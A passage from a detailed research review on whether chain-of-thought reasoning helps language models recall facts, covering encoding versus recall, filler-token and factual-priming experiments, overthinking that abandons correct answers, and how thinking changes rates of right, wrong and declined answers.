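| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
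| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |

(The three middle columns cover encoded facts only.)

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the models failed to encode fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The share that they encoded but couldn't recall, even with thinking, rose from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size improves storage more than recall. But direct recall also improved a great deal, from 6 percent of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47 percent in the largest.

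### How much depends on the definitions

The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four tests in a separate set. Suppose the six tests were equally hard, and a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each one, independently. It would encode 99 percent of the facts but know only 66 percent.

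Real answers aren't independent, and part of the gap remains under a fairer comparison. GPT-5 directly answered both versions of the ordinary question for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both versions of the reversed question for 74 percent. So it failed on about one encoded fact in six when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text. That rate is a better guide than the headline figure to how often a user would run into the problem.

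The encoding test might also overstate what a model has stored, because about a hundred words of context can make an answer easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the context shouldn't give away. They also raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but only about 5 to 20 percent of the facts it hadn't encoded. If thinking only improved the model's guesses, it should help about as much with facts that weren't encoded. (A later blog post by Calderon and colleagues gives the second range as 5 to 15 percent, but the paper's own figures work out at 19 percent for GPT-5-mini.)

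For the leading models, this comparison depends on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them. GPT-5-mini is a better test because it failed to encode about 360. Thinking recovered 19 percent of those and 52 percent of the encoded facts.

Calderon and colleagues also consider whether thinking could have helped by making the answers more varied, so that more of them were right by luck. Variety would raise the chance of at least one right answer out of eight, but it wouldn't make a model right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking improved both that chance and consistency. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less consistent. GPT-4.1, also prompted, improved modestly on both.

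The benefit may therefore depend on training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that training aimed at recall can increase the benefit.

The other possibility is that models inferred the answers from related facts. A model that doesn't remember where Oasis first played might guess the Boardwalk because it knows that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. This is harder to rule out because a model that hasn't stored one fact about a band has probably stored fewer related facts too, so inference would also work better for encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues consider recall the simpler explanation because each question needs only one fact. That is plausible for most of the questions, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

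### Rare facts and reversed questions

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

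Thinking also raised GPT-5's score more on reversed questions (19 points) than on ordinary ones (12), which almost closed the gap between the two.

These gains were larger mainly because there were more facts to recover. Thinking is no better at recovering rare facts than popular ones, and may be worse. It recovered 55 percent of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 73 percent of the popular ones. For GPT-5, it recovered the answer in 73 percent of the failures on reversed questions and 70 percent of those on ordinary ones.

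Reversed questions do seem to be hard because models struggle to recall the answer. When models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions than on ordinary ones. This suggests that they had stored the link between the two names and could recognise it from either name. But the wrong options may also have been easier to rule out on the reversed questions.

### Facts that thinking loses

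The WikiProfile figures count the facts that a model recovers by thinking but not the ones it loses. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that thinking makes models miss some facts they would otherwise recall. They say this makes their totals for thinking slightly too high, but they don't report how often it happens.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* reports how often thinking changed Qwen3 models' answers on TriviaQA from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B got 61.2 percent of the questions right. Thinking corrected wrong answers on 10.2 percent of all questions and made right answers wrong on 6.3 percent, or about one in ten of the answers that had been correct. The net gain was about 4 points. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost more than one in five of its correct answers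 but still gained about 7 points overall.

On Natural Questions, gains and losses were closer. Thinking corrected 9.6 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers and overturned 7.6 percent.

In an example from the paper, the model responds directly and correctly answers that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom.

Some of these losses are due to chance, because the models chose their tokens partly at random and the paper compares one answer from each mode. WikiProfile requires more than half of the gradable answers to be right, which removes some of this noise, so its models may have lost fewer facts.

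### A hundred answers with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answer each question in SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off. The questions from EntityQuestions were about who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company made a product or which music label represented an artist.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and the gain was often larger at high k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets a model produce some correct answers that it almost never gives when answering directly.

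They combine the results for all values of k into one number, Ω. Let r(k) be the relative gain at k, which is pass@k with thinking minus pass@k without it, divided by pass@k without it. Then:

Ω = [1·r(1) + 2·r(2) + … + 100·r(100)] / (1 + 2 + … + 100)

Values of k above 50 carry three quarters of the weight, so Ω mostly measures what a model can produce in many attempts. It also favours weak models, because a rise from 5 to 10 percent counts as a gain of 100 percent, while a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as a gain of only 20 percent. This may partly explain why Ω was highest for the least capable model, Qwen3-32B.

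If thinking helped by breaking questions into steps, the 97 more complex questions in SimpleQA Verified should have gained the most. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence of this. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't be confident that thinking helped on those questions at all. They acknowledge that a sample of 97 could easily miss a real difference. The gain on the other 903 questions matters more, because those questions can't be broken into steps.

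### Thinking with the content removed

Gekhman and colleagues then investigated how thinking helps on questions that don't require reasoning. They suspected that the extra computation might help regardless of what the text said, and called this the computational buffer effect. To test it, they replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

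With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with thinking off to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

The researchers also tried the phrase only once, to control for any extra practice the model had with thinking on. Repeating it worked consistently better, so the amount of computation mattered. But the 5.6-point rise on SimpleQA Verified is the difference between using filler and switching thinking off, so it may include some benefit from thinking mode itself.

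Filler also helped with the question about Mary Engle Pennington, which the model had got wrong with thinking off. The model gave the correct year after a long run of filler, but not after a single "Let me think." This makes it less likely that the original chain of thought helped because of its plan to search the web, which took up much of it.

Filler can help because the model can do more computation on the question at each filler token and use the internal results from all those positions when it answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this gets around the fixed depth of a single forward pass. But fixed filler, unlike an ordinary chain of thought, can't carry a result forward in its text, so it adds parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

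Similarly, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions that combine a fact with a sum, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

On SimpleQA Verified, Ω rose with more filler, with small fluctuations, until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, or roughly 500 repetitions of the phrase. It fell steadily from 4,096 tokens onward. A model has probably never seen a phrase repeated thousands of times in its own thinking, so the strange input may explain the decline more than the amount of computation does. No length of filler matched real thinking on this measure.

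### Related facts

The content of the thinking must therefore also help. Gekhman and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that the model mostly listed possible answers, described searches it might do and recalled related facts, with few logical steps. They suspected that recalling related facts made the answer easier to recall, much as psychologists have found that thinking of one concept helps people remember related ones. The researchers call this factual priming.

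They tested the idea in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from each chain of thought.
2. Another model removed any that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked the question to the correct answer, or to the answer the model had given.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with the remaining facts in front of it.

Even with thinking off, the short list of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k. The model did even better with thinking on and the list in place of the chain of thought, matching full thinking on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens. Meaningless text of similar length helped much less in both cases, so extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain.

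When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla." With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the tenth king from the list and gave the model the remaining names with thinking off, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

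This example may involve more than priming. Once the model has listed the first nine kings, it only has to say who came after the ninth, which is an easier question. The list also rules out nine wrong answers. Making a list and continuing it is a simple form of step-by-step work, even though the question asks for a single fact.

A list of facts can also contain the right answer even if no statement links it to the question. Gekhman and colleagues controlled for this by removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than meaningless text.

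True but unrelated facts would have been a harder test than meaningless text. The lists of facts also presumably differed between chains of thought. Varying the prompt varies the answers, which can raise pass@k even if the facts aren't relevant. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the thinking helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by priming the model's memory.

### False facts in the chain of thought

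The facts a model recalls while thinking may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a web search. They called a chain of thought clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded chains with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of the clean chains led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of the hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

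Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten chains of each kind, and excluded questions the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the success rate of the hallucinated chains against that of the clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would follow a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

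If the line for SimpleQA Verified starts near zero, then on a question that clean chains answer correctly 50 percent of the time, chains containing a false fact would be correct about 42 percent of the time. This gap is much smaller than the overall gap, which suggests that question difficulty explains most of the latter.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten clean chains, and random error in those rates flattens the fitted line even if false facts do no harm. Comparing the two rates directly within each question would provide stronger evidence. The false fact also might not cause the wrong answer, because a model that remembers a topic poorly on one attempt could get both the related fact and the answer wrong.

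False facts in a chain of thought can help identify wrong answers, whether or not they cause them. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that answers only from chains of thought whose facts are all correct, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. The system would have limited practical use because it needs web searches to check the facts and could search for the answer instead. The researchers suggest rewarding models for recalling correct facts during training.

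### What one answer gains

Most of these experiments measure pass@k, which can rise sharply while single-answer accuracy barely improves. If thinking raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 percent to 3 percent, pass@100 rises from about 10 percent to 95 percent, but someone who asks once still gets a wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

These are the chances, in percent, that a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash is correct:

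| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Thinking on | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Thinking on, only chains that contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Thinking on, only chains whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

(The last three rows leave out 25 SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions for which the model produced no suitable chain.)

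Thinking therefore raises the accuracy of a single answer by about 7 points on one test and 11 on the other. These gains are worthwhile, but the model still gets more than 70 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrong.

Filler alone provides about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and almost nine tenths on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the pass@k benefit of thinking to the recalled facts. For a single answer, though, the content of the thinking adds less than 2 points over filler. The recalled facts seem to matter mainly for answers that the model rarely gives.

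WikiProfile's standard is closer to what a user experiences, because one lucky correct answer out of eight isn't enough for a fact to count as known. When thinking recovers a fact by this standard, a user who asks once will probably get the right answer.

### Recall and the information ceiling

These results are compatible with the theorem that Zhao and colleagues use, because a model that recalls a stored fact is using information it already has. They are also compatible with the researchers' experiments, which mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking. Some thinking can help a model recall a fact even if more thinking adds nothing, as happened in the filler experiment.

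The main disagreement is about why the gains stop. Zhao and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing information. On WikiProfile, however, GPT-5 still failed to recall 12.2 percent of the facts that it had encoded, and another 4.0 percent that it had neither encoded nor worked out. Three quarters of its remaining failures were therefore on facts it had stored, so a model can stop improving well before it has recalled everything it stores.

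This may not hold for SimpleQA. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, whereas SimpleQA's questions are more obscure and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Direct accuracy is lower on SimpleQA and the relative gain from thinking is larger, so Gekhman and colleagues think that models store these facts but that they are harder to recall. But direct accuracy would also be low if the models had never stored many of the facts.

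When thinking helps a small model little, missing facts are the more likely explanation. In the TriviaQA study, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on TriviaQA, but only from 4.2 to 5.0 percent on the original SimpleQA. The net gain equaled 9 percent of the answers the model got wrong without thinking on TriviaQA, and 1 percent on SimpleQA. One would expect this if the model had stored many of the TriviaQA facts but few of the SimpleQA facts.

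For larger models, researchers could settle much of the question by running WikiProfile's encoding test on SimpleQA. For each question, they would give the model a source passage that stops just before the answer and see whether the model could complete it. They would also need to vary the amount of thinking on WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues used the default thinking setting for the models trained to think, so their results don't show whether more thinking would have recovered the remaining facts.

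## Whether longer thinking abandons correct answers

A model may reach the right answer early in its chain of thought, continue, and finish with a wrong one. Comparing only its direct answer with its final one misses this. Most of the researchers who have looked for this pattern used mathematics problems, and they found it there. If it happened mainly on factual questions, it could explain why thinking lowers some scores in history and political science.

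### Cutting a chain of thought at every line

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let models finish their chains of thought, then cut each chain off at every line break. After each cut, they added a sentence in the model's voice saying it suddenly had the answer, followed by the start of an answer box for the model to fill in. They also did this with no chain of thought. The results show where the model first gives a correct answer and whether it still gives that answer at the end.

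If the final answer is still right, everything after that first correct answer was harmless extra length, which the researchers call verbose overthinking. If the final answer is wrong, they call it harmful overthinking. These are their results for two models on text-only tests, in percent of all questions:

| Model and test | Right with no thinking | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
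|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

The last column counts correct answers reached anywhere along the chain, while the overturning rate counts only correct direct answers. Despite the correct answers lost, thinking raised accuracy by 19 to 33 points over answering at once.

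Much of the extra length was harmless. Stopping at the first correct answer would have cut Qwen3's reasoning chains on AIME from an average of 373 lines to 30. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found that models write about the same amount after the first step whether or not it already gives the right answer.

Stopping a model at its first correct answer requires already knowing the answer, though. The "right at some point" column is closer to pass@k, with the k answers taken from one chain of thought instead of k separate ones. Like pass@k, it rises with the number of tries.

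### How many of the early answers were luck

Qwen3 wrote about 125 lines per GPQA question, so the researchers made it answer each question about 126 times. On half of the questions it finally got wrong, at least one earlier answer was correct. Random guessing would produce a similar rate. With four options per question, a model that made two independent guesses before its final wrong answer would get at least one right 44 percent of the time, and a model that made three would do so 58 percent of the time. So if Qwen3 switched between guesses a few times on questions it couldn't answer, that could produce the whole GPQA result.

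Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing answer formats. They tested five models on six sets of questions about images. Among questions that a model had solved at some point, the final answer was wrong for 11 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of the open ones. Luck should produce the opposite pattern, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only a few options. They suggest that a list of options helps a model keep a right answer because it only has to check those options, whereas an open question doesn't limit the answers it can consider.

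Luck is a poor explanation on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But the format comparison doesn't show why open questions do worse. They may be harder, and harder questions lead to longer chains with more chances to change the answer. Asking the same questions in both formats would separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. The AIME rates also come from an exam with only 30 problems, so a third is about ten problems.

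The researchers report that the chance that a model is still right falls to about 20 percent roughly 100 lines after it first reaches the correct answer. This figure makes longer thinking look more harmful than it is. Models that are sure of an answer tend to stop, so the chains that continue for another 100 lines probably come from the questions the model found hardest.

### Answers that models state themselves

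When a model is forced to answer before it finishes reasoning, its answer may be only a guess that still needed checking. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoided this problem by counting only the answers that models state unprompted in their chains of thought. They studied eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests.

After stating an answer, a model rarely changed it. More than 90 percent of later checks ended with the same answer, right or wrong. Checking took up 17 to 48 percent of all tokens. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first stated ones, so the models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones. They also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking might have been more useful.

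*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit from checking. After stating an answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five mistakes, all in formatting, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Models do abandon right answers, but at their usual reasoning lengths they seem to correct wrong answers slightly more often than they abandon right ones. The evidence is that stopping them early lowered accuracy in two studies. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, its chains became 30 percent shorter and its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row, which halved the length and lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent.

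### Accuracy at larger and larger budgets

The balance can change beyond those usual lengths. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make two models think for 500 to 16,000 tokens. These are the results for one of them, the 32-billion-parameter R1-32B, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A loss is a right answer that becomes wrong, and a repair is the reverse.

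| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Losses per repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 48.2 | 0.51 |
| 6,000 | 52.5 | 0.74 |
| 8,000 | 54.8 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 55.6 | 1.18 |
| 12,000 | 54.9 | 1.67 |
| 16,000 | 53.1 | 2.84 |

The number of correct answers rises by about 28, then falls by only about five after 10,000 tokens. That fall of 2.5 points could easily be chance, since the standard error would be about 2.2 points if the extra thinking changed whether a tenth of the answers were right. On the 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy dropped from 55.8 to 54.9 percent between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a difference of less than one problem.

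The last column doesn't fit the accuracies. Accuracy rises from one budget to the next only if repairs outnumber losses. It rose between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, yet the ratio of losses to repairs listed at 10,000 is 1.18.

The caption on the corresponding AIME table defines each ratio as covering all changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. This would explain the ratio of 1.18, since accuracy does fall after the peak. But under this definition, the ratio at 8,000 should also be above 1, because accuracy is lower at 16,000 than at 8,000, and there should be no ratio at 16,000.

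The AIME counts are worse. The table lists 31 losses from 1,000 tokens onward and 79 from 12,000 onward, although the first count should include the second. It also lists 142 repairs against those 31 losses, a net gain of 111 correct answers on only 60 problems. The accuracies are safer to rely on than the ratios, but they have oddities too. An accuracy of 48.2 percent on 198 questions doesn't give a whole number of correct answers, even though the researchers describe deterministic answers rather than an average over several attempts.

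*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that accuracy falls. The researchers used budget forcing on three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On all three mathematics tests, accuracy first rose and then fell. In one case it rose from 82.2 percent at 385 tokens to 87.3 percent at 1,100, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980. That 17-point drop is much too large to be explained by a handful of questions.

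Ghosal and colleagues think that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which can help or hurt. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line and earn more reward the closer they are to the right one. If d is the distance from the model's typical answer to the right answer, and s is the combined spread of the model's answers and of the reward, the expected reward is proportional to:

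(1/s) · exp(−d² / 2s²)

This is greatest when s equals d. A model whose typical answer is far off benefits from more variety until s reaches d, and does worse beyond that. A model whose typical answer is already right has d = 0, so any extra variety hurts.

In the smallest model, the answers did become more varied as the researchers forced it to keep thinking. This account is still crude, since a mathematics answer that is nearly right earns no credit, but it would explain why accuracy falls first on easy problems. On the MATH problems, Zhou and colleagues found the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

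If the problem is that a model's answers vary too much, it is better to use the tokens to generate several separate chains of reasoning and take the most common answer. Ghosal and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 20 percent this way. Zhao and colleagues found that the same method helped little on factual questions, perhaps because voting can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong.

### How models talk themselves out of an answer

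Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen cases in which R1-32B lost a correct answer on AIME. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, the writing became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

Their main example is a counting problem. With 4,000 tokens, the model correctly answers 220. With 8,000, it decides to check the result another way, suspects that it has counted some cases twice and lowers the answer to 198. (The paper labels this Problem 7 of AIME 2024, but neither of that year's two exams has 220 as the answer to Problem 7.)

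The sample has more cases than AIME has problems, so some problems must appear more than once. Budget forcing may also have contributed to the reconsiderations, since a model made to continue from the word "Wait" will naturally look for a mistake.

Calculation errors seem to be a minor cause of abandoned correct answers. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 such cases from image questions. Misreading the image or faulty logic was the most common cause for every model on every test. For example, one question was about what would happen in a food web if gulls disappeared. The model first answered, correctly, that krill would decrease, but later switched to herring, even though by its own explanation herring would increase.

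### Forced length and natural length

These experiments may create the problem they measure. A model left alone would usually have stopped, and it may have had little training in continuing from a "Wait" that researchers inserted. This objection applies fully to Ghosal and colleagues' long chains and to much of Zhou and colleagues' data. It applies less to Caldarella and colleagues, who forced the intermediate answers but let the models decide how long to think.

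Zhou and colleagues tried to answer this objection by running R1-32B without forcing on 560 problems from AIME and MATH. The model got 71.9 percent right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7 percent right when it wrote more than 12,000. Accuracy fell with length at about the same rate in these natural chains as in forced ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because models write more on hard problems. Of the chains longer than 8,000 tokens, 78 percent were for problems at the two hardest levels, so the difficulty of the problems may explain the lower accuracy.

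*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation in its analysis of 960 natural chains that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for AIME problems. On hard problems, chains shorter than 2,000 tokens were right 88 percent of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were almost never right. Comparing chains of similar length partly addresses this limitation. In the shortest fifth, the wrong chains recomputed the same numbers about three times as often as the right ones. This is a sign that the model was going in circles, but being stuck may have caused the repetition rather than resulted from it.

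In two of their examples, the model lost a correct answer without being forced to keep thinking. It found the answer, left it to try other approaches, and used up its tokens without giving a final answer. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such losses are uncommon once a model has stated an answer. The steep declines at very long budgets come from forced chains, so they are weak evidence about models that choose their own length.

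### A medical answer lost

Of these experiments, the medical study *m1* comes closest to testing factual knowledge. It put the best thinking budget at about 4,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues warn in their summary that accuracy may fall beyond that budget, but their results section describes gains that level off. Either way, the 4,000-token figure may reflect how they trained the models, which had rarely seen reasoning that long. Most chains of thought in the training data were around 1,000 tokens, and few exceeded 3,000.

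Budget forcing sometimes made the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One question describes a ten-year-old girl with Turner's syndrome whose kidneys are joined at their lower ends. The task is to identify the structure that stopped the kidneys from rising to their normal position before birth. The model first gave the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When the researchers forced it to think again, it generated false statements about anatomy and changed its answer.

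This looks like a failure of recall. In the AIME example, the model reconsidered a count that it could in principle have redone correctly. Here, reconsidering led it to a false "fact", and checking its own memory would not reliably expose the error. Huang and colleagues conclude that faulty knowledge makes a model's reasoning unstable. That is plausible, but they give only examples and don't count how many right answers the forcing turned wrong.

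They also expect repeated checking to help in mathematics, unlike in medicine. Ghosal and colleagues found that forced checking eventually lowered mathematics scores too, which weakens that contrast.

### What lost answers can and can't show about facts

Models abandon correct answers in mathematics as well as in history and law, and they may do so more often on AIME than on most factual tests. Mathematics scores still rise, because thinking corrects many more answers than it loses. Overturned answers in history or law therefore don't show that thinking is unsuited to factual questions. Any real difference between the two kinds of question must lie in the balance between answers corrected and answers lost, which on MMLU varied with both subject and model size.

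There are also reasons to expect a different balance for factual questions. A model can find a mistake in a sum by working through it again, because the numbers are all given, but it can't check a half-remembered date this way. On the other hand, a model that is sure of a date has little reason to reconsider it, and a short question gives it less to misread.

Very little research tracks what happens to a single recalled fact during a long chain of thought, especially in large models. The TriviaQA study of Qwen3 models compared answers with thinking off and on, so it can't show whether a model reached the right answer while thinking and then abandoned it. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) examined chains of thought for factual questions and found that models often went on to consult irrelevant documents after completing the steps they needed. But its multi-hop questions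 came with the documents, so the models didn't have to recall the facts.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the losses in mathematics to more varied answers. More variety would also make a model sometimes miss a fact that it otherwise always gets right. But this can't be the main effect of thinking on WikiProfile, because Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistent there.

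The cutting method would suit SimpleQA or WikiProfile well, because without answer options, a model seldom changes a wrong name or date to the right one by luck. Researchers would need several chains for each question and a record of both the answers models state themselves and the forced ones. They would also have to let the models decline to answer, because on SimpleQA most of the new wrong answers that come with longer thinking replace an "I don't know" rather than a correct answer.

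## Right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer

A wrong answer and an "I don't know" lower a model's accuracy equally. That suits a quiz with no penalty for guessing, but someone looking up a drug dose would much rather have no answer than a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues separately counted right answers, wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer, first with thinking off and on, and then at increasing levels of effort.

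### Thinking off and on

Six of their models can answer with or without thinking. With thinking on, the researchers allowed only a modest amount, such as low effort for GPT-5 and a budget of 256 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell below shows the result with thinking off and then on. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last, calculated from the others, is the percentage of attempted questions that the model got right.

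| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 38 → 36 |
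| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 8 → 9 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 | 58 → 81 |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 26 → 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 58.0 → 41.3 | 40 → 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 7.6 → 10.1 | 55 → 59 |
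| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 | 11 → 31 |
| Qwen3-14B, FRAMES | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 | 19 → 35 |

On SimpleQA, thinking helped GPT-5 by any standard. It answered more questions, got twice as many right and got fewer wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also looks much better if one counts only its right answers, which rose from 12.6 to 22.4 percent, mostly because it attempted 70.5 percent of the questions instead of 41.7 percent. Its answers were hardly more reliable than before, so its wrong answers rose too. If it had answered the extra questions at its old success rate of 30 percent, its accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points, almost all of the 9.8 it gained. By the same calculation, attempting more questions accounts for only about 5 of the 21 points GPT-5 gained.

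Even so, thinking may have improved Gemini's recall. If a model declines the questions it is least likely to get right, its answers should become less reliable as it declines fewer, but Gemini's didn't. Either thinking helped it recall more facts, or its refusals with thinking off had little to do with which questions it could answer correctly. Making the model answer every question in both modes would help distinguish these explanations.

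By contrast, the two Qwen3 models declined more SimpleQA questions without getting more right. About nine in ten of the answers Qwen3-8B still gave were wrong, so it wasn't good at choosing which questions to decline.

On FRAMES, all six models got more questions right, and a larger share of the answers they gave were correct. If GPT-5 had kept its earlier success rate of 58 percent on the questions it attempted, attempting more questions would account for about 32 of the 50 points it gained.

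### What the models were told

For GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, Zhao and colleagues left out the instruction to answer only when sure, because it made both models decline more than 80 percent of the questions. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers without thinking (82.4 percent) is therefore not fairly comparable to GPT-5's (24.5 percent).

GPT-5 mini's two results can be compared with each other because both modes used the same prompt. The prompt contained no invitation to decline, but the model declined 37.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions with thinking on, up from 2.6 percent with it off. So thinking can make a model more cautious without an instruction to that effect.

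Claude Sonnet 4's prompt did change between the modes. With thinking on, it included a token budget and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS." These additions could have affected how often the model answered. Its accuracy gains of 2 to 3 points are also small enough to be due to chance, so Claude's rows are the weakest evidence in the table.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Whether thinking helped Gemini on SimpleQA depends on how bad a wrong answer is. A simple way to take this into account is to subtract a penalty:

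score = right − λ × wrong

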